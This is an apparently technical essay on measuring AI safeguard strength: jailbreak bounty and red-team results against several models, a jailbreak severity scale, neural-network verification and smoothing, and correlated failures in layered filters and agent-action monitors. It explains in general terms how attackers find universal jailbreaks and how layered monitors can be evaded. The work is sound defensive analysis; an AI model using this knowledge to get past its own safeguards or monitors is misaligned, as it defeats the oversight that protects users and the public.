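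The $14,200 figure comes instead from the zero-failure bound. If 1,000 random combinations contain no universal jailbreak, then at 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all combinations are universal. With more than 100 million combinations, that still allows 300,000 working jailbreaks. The researchers convert such a bound into money and conclude that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation gives a minimum for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The same figure appears for biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the random search also found nothing. It reflects the size of the search and does not show that these safeguards are equally strong.

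The leaderboard leaves out attacks that learn from the model's responses, because running them against every model would cost too much. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic built an automated attacker that does learn from responses, and it got the model to complete 57% of a set of short cyber tasks. These results do not contradict each other, because the two tests used different tasks and some of Anthropic's also have legitimate uses. But a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would probably think Opus 4.8 is safer than it is. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard that a secure model should pass, and the evidence supports that use.

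Success rates are most useful for comparing versions of a safeguard against the same attacker. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5, which is good evidence of improvement. The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard are closer to what a determined attacker faces, but they are expensive to measure and depend on the expert. The monetary cost of an attack can be compared between companies if they all use the same toolkit. There is no fixed way to convert between these three measures.

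### The evidence for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's launch announcement said that an outside bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The system card gives the time only as "on the order of" 1,000 hours, which Anthropic estimated from about 100,000 attempts, or about 36 seconds per attempt. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, which would be about 20 hours of work at the same pace.

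Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, adds newer tests. The table lists the main results for cyber misuse. Most of the outside companies that tested the Fable 5 safeguards also worked on a variant of Opus 4.8.

| Safeguards | Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
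| Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions; partial success on longer tasks |
| Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | Two efforts of about five days | No universal jailbreak; one difficult task and several simpler ones completed |
| Fable 5 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
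| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; 11 possible breaks |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No usable harmful output |

The Institute described its result as interim and warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time to adapt its methods to long tasks. Still, its specialists achieved more in a few days than participants in the public bounty contest did in an estimated 1,000 hours. The participants could not send requests from a program or return to an earlier point after a block, both of which an attacker with ordinary API access could do.

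An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 200 queries, both of which also had legitimate uses. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's own automated attacker and blocked considerably less harmless security work. Because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grader since testing the older models, it reran the test on them instead of using their old scores.

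### Deciding what counts as a break

Whether the 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 count as breaks depends on the rules used to judge them. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy permits the help the model gave in one case and the individual requests in the other ten. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, code that uses a software flaw, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. That may be right, but testing only whether Fable 5.1 broke a rule doesn't measure how much it helped the attacker.

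A similar dispute took Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could do everything described in the researchers' report. The government evidently considered the case more serious than Anthropic did, at least at first. Anthropic regarded it as a minor intrusion into its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution.

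Anthropic has since published a draft framework for judging jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but every scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

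Measuring harm against existing tools is sensible, since blocking something that any search engine provides protects nobody. But the severity level can then fall while the safeguard stays equally weak, and the developer has an interest in scoring the attacker's gain low. The framework also changes what a headline claim covers. In June, Anthropic emphasised that testers had found no universal jailbreak, and in September it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" one. The September claim is weaker because a universal jailbreak would score zero for how easily attackers can obtain it if specialists took months to find it and kept it confidential.

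### What "none found in 1,000 hours" shows

The zero-failure bound applies to hours of testing as well as to separate tests, provided that testers find universal jailbreaks at random moments and at a constant rate. After 1,000 hours without one, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours. The test therefore supports a claim that finding one takes at least about 333 hours on average, a third of the time tested, and only for attackers with the same skill, access and persistence as the testers.

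Many people's short testing sessions are not equivalent to one person's sustained work, even if the total hours are the same. If 500 people spend two hours each, most will try the same obvious ideas, and none will find an attack that takes a week of continuous work. Roche's attack on Infineon's chips took him about two years on and off, and a thousand people with an afternoon each would probably have missed it.

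The result also doesn't cover jailbreaks that work for only one task. Participants in the public bounty found two of these, on simpler tasks, and someone who wants one particular piece of malware doesn't need a universal jailbreak. Another reason for caution is that the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its trends report.

Even so, the 1,000 hours are useful evidence. If a universal jailbreak had been easy to find, contestants would very likely have found one in 100,000 attempts. The result supports the claim that casual attackers, working by hand through an ordinary interface, will rarely get past these safeguards for a wide range of tasks. Anthropic itself expected only that the classifiers would hold up for several days against continuous attack by top experts.

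### How far the smartcard comparison goes

Smartcard laboratories also make claims about attack effort based on a limited search, and some of their rules transfer well. They separate finding an attack from repeating it, as Anthropic's framework does in its last two scores. They also keep track of privileged access. An outside attacker has no copy of Anthropic's automated attacker, which runs on a model without refusal training, just as a thief has no open sample. The Opus 4.8 variant in the bounty resembles a sibling product, so testers should confirm anything they learn from it on the real target.

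ENISA's guideline for a new chip is three person-months, or roughly 480 working hours. The public bounty exceeded that in total hours, but the longest specialist tests of Fable 5 and 5.1 lasted about two weeks.

The smartcard scoring table does not transfer to language models, because a jailbreak can take almost no effort to copy. If an expert finds one within a week using public information and an ordinary computer, identification scores about 8 points. Exploitation scores nothing if anyone can paste the text into a chat window. Even if the search took several kinds of expert more than four months, the total would be 14, and the lowest rating starts at 16, so no safeguard could get a rating against such an attack, however long it took to find.

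Some jailbreaks are harder to reuse. The successful approaches against Fable 5.1 were specific to their tasks and took a lot of manual work. A safeguard that makes attackers repeat this work for every task gives more protection than one that only delays the first jailbreak. Testers could measure the repeated work by giving a written jailbreak to someone who did not develop it and timing how long that person takes to adapt it to a new task.

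The company that runs a model also has an advantage over a card manufacturer, because it can change the safeguard for every user at once. By 30 June, less than three weeks after the suspension, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms in routine programming. Nobody can update the safeguards for every user of a model whose weights anyone can download.

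The same flexibility makes test results go out of date quickly. Between June and September 2026, Fable 5 received the new classifier, Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards, and Fable 5.1 came out. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology. FAR.AI had tested Fable 5 in mid-July, so its biology result describes the stricter safeguards. A new version can also improve in one area and get worse in another. Expert-chosen combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

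AI attackers weaken the comparison further. The smartcard table gives points for expertise and time because skilled people are scarce and can only do one thing at a time. An automated attacker can run in many copies at once, and anyone with the program can use it without expertise. FAR.AI's random search needed no expert judgement while it ran, but found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at $58 each. For attacks that a program can carry out, a budget in requests or dollars describes the attacker better than expert hours. Developers can use the same programs to retest every new version before release, which they could hardly afford with human experts alone.

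## Mathematical guarantees for neural networks

Attack tests can find a jailbreak but cannot show that none exists. For some neural networks, a mathematical proof can rule out every attack within a defined set of inputs, usually all those within a stated distance of one example. If $f(x)$ is the network's decision on input $x$, $d$ measures distance and $\varepsilon$ is the limit, the proof has to establish that

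$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

Two distances are commonly used to measure changes to an image. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it still allows an attacker to change every pixel slightly. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows an attacker to change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

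### A proof for two hidden units

Suppose a toy control looks at two pixels, whose brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ runs from 0 to 1, and blocks the image if the score $s$ is above zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) \qquad s = 1 - h_1 - h_2$$

Both pixels start at 0.5, so the score is 1. The attacker may change each of them by up to 0.3 and wants to get the image through.

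Exact verification relies on each hidden unit being either on, when it passes its input along, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula. If the first unit is on and the second is off, then $s = 1 - x_1 + x_2$. A linear formula is lowest at a corner of the allowed region, here $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, where $s$ is 0.4. If the first unit is off and the second is on, the lowest score is also 0.4. Both units are off only when the pixels are equal, which gives a score of 1, and they are never both on. The score therefore never falls below 0.4, so the attack is impossible. The decision first changes at a distance of 0.5, when one pixel can reach 1 and the other 0.

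A network with $k$ such units has up to $2^k$ patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Most patterns cannot occur, and good verifiers skip many at a time. But *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that exact verification is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the networks grow.

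Bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of individual values, takes less computation. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.6, and the score is at least $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the score stays positive, because it allows for both units reaching 0.6 at once, which cannot happen. Plain ranges can prove the toy control safe only for changes below 0.25, half the true distance.

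Better tools bound each unit by a straight line, which keeps track of how the units depend on the input. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, the lines are

$$h_1 \le 0.3 + 0.5z \qquad h_2 \le 0.3 - 0.5z$$

When the tool adds them, $z$ cancels, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 0.6 and the score is at least 0.4, which is the exact answer. In larger networks, the bounds are usually still somewhat loose. The tool then picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

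### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
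|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 4,000 | Paraphrases keep the sentence's label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Any pixel value may change by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
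| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG16 but left over a third undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy transformer problems, so the undecided share would be lower for typical images. The VGG16 result is some evidence against the National Academies' judgement that these methods do not scale to large networks, but even the smallest language model in the bit-flip experiments was much larger, with 3.8 billion parameters.

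A verifier is software and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proofs may be correct, but the scoring can't confirm this, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed images on which a standard attack succeeded. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

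Many verifiers model the network using exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results at every step. A score that the verifier places just on one side of the threshold can therefore fall on the other side in practice.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer, without analysing the network itself. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the frequency of each answer cannot change much.

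Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far this protection reaches. Suppose there are two possible answers and the network gives the winning one with probability $p$ when the noise is random. The majority answer then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the two answers and the attacker heads directly for it. Moving the input by a distance $r$ then lowers the winning probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

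The theorem assumes nothing about the network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the guarantee applies only to the vote, and the network on its own can be as fragile as before.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the program uses a lower confidence bound from its samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the bound at 99.9% confidence is

$$p \ge 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993 \qquad \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.8$$

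The certified radius can be no more than about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$, even if the network gives the same answer for every possible image. Raising the limit to $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way. A larger $\sigma$, which means more noise, also raises the limit, but heavy noise makes the image harder to recognise.

Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. If the control fails open when it abstains, the attacker succeeds without changing the majority answer.

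### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly and for which it can prove a radius of at least the stated size. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. They described smoothing as the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet.

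A competing approach has since reached a similar scale. It builds the network so that its scores never change by more than the input does, a property called 1-Lipschitz. If the winning score leads the runner-up by $m$, no change to the input smaller than $m/\sqrt{2}$ in Euclidean distance can change the decision. Calculating this guarantee takes one run of the network and no sampling. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained such a network with 2 billion parameters.

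| ImageNet result | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 1-Lipschitz | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0, smoothing certified more images in 2019 than the new network did in 2026. But certifying one image by smoothing took 110 seconds on a graphics card, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Both methods also lose accuracy on unaltered photographs. The network that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1.0 misclassifies 59% of them.

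Smoothing has improved too. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image, since the best level varies between images. They report a 17.1% gain over earlier work on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, with about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently lead for Euclidean distance.

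For the maximum distance, the competition report gives results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object. A network trained to make proofs easier classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

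### Text filters and language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise is meaningless for the word fragments that a language model reads, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The Lipschitz approach also has trouble with language models, because their attention layers, which combine information from different words, have no upper limit on how fast the output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

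The text filter in the competition avoids the problem by working on sentence vectors. Its developers took sentences such as "Are you human?" questions to a chatbot, generated versions with paraphrasing or typing errors, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label, and it succeeded for 39% of the boxes.

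Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produces the classifier's input numbers. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

SmoothLLM applies the voting idea to jailbreaks. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each altered copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability $q$, the defence holds with probability

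$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} q^t (1-q)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% if $q$ is 0.8, but only 37% if $q$ is 0.4. Calculating $q$ requires an assumption about the attack. The formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attack is a string of characters added to a request, and that it fails once at least $k$ of those characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In its tests, the success rate of attacks declined gradually as more characters changed, so it proposes a weaker assumption in which the attack may still succeed with a small probability.

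The weaker assumption is more realistic, but it still describes only attacks that researchers have measured. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for a prompt that still works when it contains spelling mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' theorem avoids this limitation because it covers every change within the radius, however the attacker found it.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the analysis to smoothing defences in general and proposes one that also works on closed models. Voting over ten copies of each prompt takes a chatbot roughly ten times the computation. The revised Constitutional Classifiers, which offer no proof, increased computation by about 24%.

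### What an attacker can do outside the proof

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a guarantee with a Euclidean radius of 1.0 leaves out some changes that hardly anyone would notice. The radius allows an attacker to turn one black pixel value white. But brightening all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 1/255 moves the picture by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 1.5$, which is outside the radius.

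Some verification problems describe physical changes. One competition benchmark tests whether a robot's classifier gives the same output when the camera moves, and the winner proved this for 93 of 100 cases. The movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and an attacker with a sticker or a mask has no reason to stay within such limits.

The certified decision can also be wrong. As Brau and colleagues explain, if a network confidently misclassifies an input, the certificate only guarantees that nearby inputs get the same wrong classification. A malware detector that classifies a malicious file as harmless could be proven to do the same after small edits to the file. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct decisions, but an attacker can still start from a malicious file whose classification is wrong or cannot be certified.

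### Components small enough to specify

Defenders of formal verification reply that proofs work well for small components with precise specifications. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, describing the aircraft's state, and five possible pieces of advice, so a rule can cover a range of flight situations instead of the neighbourhood of one example. Each of the 47 disproved cases also gives engineers a specific situation to examine. For networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, the winning verifier settled all 62 problems, proving 45 and disproving 17. Some of the rules tested require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings do.

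The reply is convincing for such components, but it doesn't help with the request classifier, whose task has no precise specification. The software around the classifier is easier to specify. Developers could prove that a retry counter never exceeds its limit, or that no request reaches the model until the classifier has returned a valid score below the threshold. The second proof would rule out the fault in which a score that is not a number lets a request through. A small verified monitor can enforce similar rules on a larger model. Developers would still have to test how many prohibited requests score below the threshold.

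## Combining several imperfect controls

When designers can neither prove a control correct nor test it completely, they usually put several in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. If the controls fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25%, and a third like them would reduce this to 0.0125%. People seldom check whether the failures are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody specifies how much protection each one adds.

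### What correlation does to the multiplication

Let $A$ be 1 if one filter misses an attack and 0 if it catches it, and let $B$ be the same for the other filter. Both filters miss when $AB = 1$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$P(\text{both}) = E[AB] = E[A]\,E[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If each filter misses with probability $p$, then $A$ and $B$ both have average $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, which gives

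$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this is 0.0025 + 0.01425, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the filters were independent. The second filter still stops two thirds of the attacks that get past the first, but under independence it would stop 95%. The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter blocks 1% of legitimate requests, the pair blocks between 1% and 2%.

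### Common causes and the beta factor

Redundant equipment can also fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* cites an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Similarly, a single disturbance can change both cores of a lockstep processor in the same way.

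IEC 61508 accounts for common-cause failures with the beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of one channel's failures whose cause also disables the other channel. Engineers estimate $\beta$ with a checklist, and measures such as separating the cables or using different kinds of sensor lower the estimate. For sensors and valves, the result is between 1% and 10%.

Suppose the operator of the chemical reactor installs a second complete shut-off, and either one can stop the feed. Each has undetected dangerous failures at a rate of $\lambda_{DU} = 2 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour, and technicians test both once a year. One shut-off alone has a failure probability per demand of $8.8 \times 10^{-4}$. For the pair,

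$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\,\lambda_{DU} T\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\,\lambda_{DU} T}{2}$$

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the other term covers failures with a common cause. The squared term has a denominator of 3, rather than the 4 that squaring $T/2$ would give, because both channels are most likely to be broken just before the test.

Without common causes of failure, the failure probability would be $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$. With $\beta$ at 5%, it is $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, and common causes account for 98% of it. The second shut-off therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 20 instead of more than 800. A third shut-off would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too.

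When failures are rare, $p^2$ is negligible and the formula for the two filters becomes $P(\text{both}) \approx \rho p$, so the correlation plays the same role as $\beta$. A correlation of 0.3 between filters therefore corresponds to a beta factor of 30%, three times the highest value the checklist gives for sensors and valves.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of a program share all its faults, so some designers have several teams write the program separately and combine the outputs by voting. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers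 with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher than expected. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made the shared mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. The specification did not cause either mistake.

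Critics objected that students are not professionals. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the launch task may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors until certain inputs expose them in several programs at once. Later experiments had better results, but not as good as multiplying the programs' failure rates predicts. In a NASA experiment, majority votes among three programs failed on average only a quarter as often as a single program. In another experiment, with more careful development, they failed about one-thirteenth as often. Knight and Leveson warned that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not reject it.

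Multiplying the failure rates of two controls would also save tests, but only if the controls were shown to fail independently. Showing that each control fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 clean tests of each. With independence, multiplying the two results would support a claim of less than one failure in a million demands, which takes about three million clean tests to show directly. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates.

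### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate and no particular mistake is popular. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine all the programs that competent developers might write for a task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$. Two programs picked at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs,

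$$P(\text{both}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The excess over multiplication is the variance of the difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of ordinary attacks and 41% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the total. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if the filters err independently on every single attack, together they miss

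$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 \approx 1.7\%$$

This matches the figure for a correlation of 0.3. A third filter of the same sort would lower it to 0.7%, not to one in 8,000. An attacker who sends only the unusual kind gets past two filters 17% of the time.

Bishop describes a refinement of the model by Littlewood and Miller in which different inputs are hard for different development methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance. If this is negative, two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. This happened with some pairs of faults in software for nuclear reactor protection. One fault produced only wrong 1s and the other only wrong 0s, so the two programs were never wrong on the same output at the same time. A designer who adds a layer should therefore look for one that has trouble with different attacks than the existing layers do.

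### Learned controls with a common background

Learned controls can fail together for many reasons. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safeguard design for generative AI, lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss whatever those examples lack. Two classifiers adapted from a base model that understands a rare language badly will probably both be weak in that language.

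Buying controls from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

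*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a modern counterpart to the experiment with 27 programs. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and having five programs vote improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

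*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. But part of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because even perfect forecasters would all be wrong in the same direction whenever something unlikely happened.

### Rules and judges for agent actions

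Answers to exam questions are only indirect evidence about security controls. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured controls that screen the actions of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. One control was a set of 174 hand-written rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 560 actions that the controls should have blocked:

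| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges from one supplier | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

About half of the actions that got past one of these judges also got past the other. The failures of a judge from a different supplier were about as strongly correlated with those of the rest. The rules failed on different actions, presumably because they work differently.

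However, an independent layer can still perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which they did not cover well. On test cases from another research team, where every control missed most of the attacks, the rules were only about halfway between full correlation and independence. Yang concludes that the data show no detectable correlation between rules and judges, which is weaker than showing independence. Nobody in these tests tried to evade the controls, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

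A layer's own miss rate is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Additional rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A judge's miss rate depends on whether "review", a verdict that passes the decision to a person, counts as a catch. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if it does and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews the action in time.

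Developers have to test the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed's *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did this with seven safeguards around a language model. Much of the correlation between the layers' failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, the combined layers let more attacks through than separate tests of each layer had predicted. There were also more false alarms than predicted. Tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them, but the complete system refused 83. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so later layers receive different input than they did when tested alone.

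Combined controls are also weaker if their responses reveal which layer blocked a request, because an attacker can then work on one layer at a time. Giving the same refusal in every case makes this harder.

### Putting a simple control around a learned one

Instead of adding another learned control, designers can enclose the learned component in something simple enough to check thoroughly. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a plain, verified fallback controller when the system gets close to danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use this design for a simulated car with a learned driving program. The monitor contains no learned parts. It measures distances with a laser scanner and uses geometry to find obstacles, and the fallback is to brake. An obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ is certain to be found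 if

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the scanner and the detection method.

The guaranteed detection distance limits how fast the car may go. Suppose the monitor always detects a metre-high obstacle within 40 metres, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the car needs $0.5v + v^2/12$ metres to stop, which reaches 40 metres at about 69 km/h. Below that speed, it stops in time even if the learned driver fails to detect the obstacle.

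The safety claim now depends on the geometry, the scanner, the brakes and the speed limit. Engineers can check these with proofs, fault injection and ordinary failure rates. Errors by the learned driver mainly affect how often the car brakes. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, so it does not cover a child running into the road.

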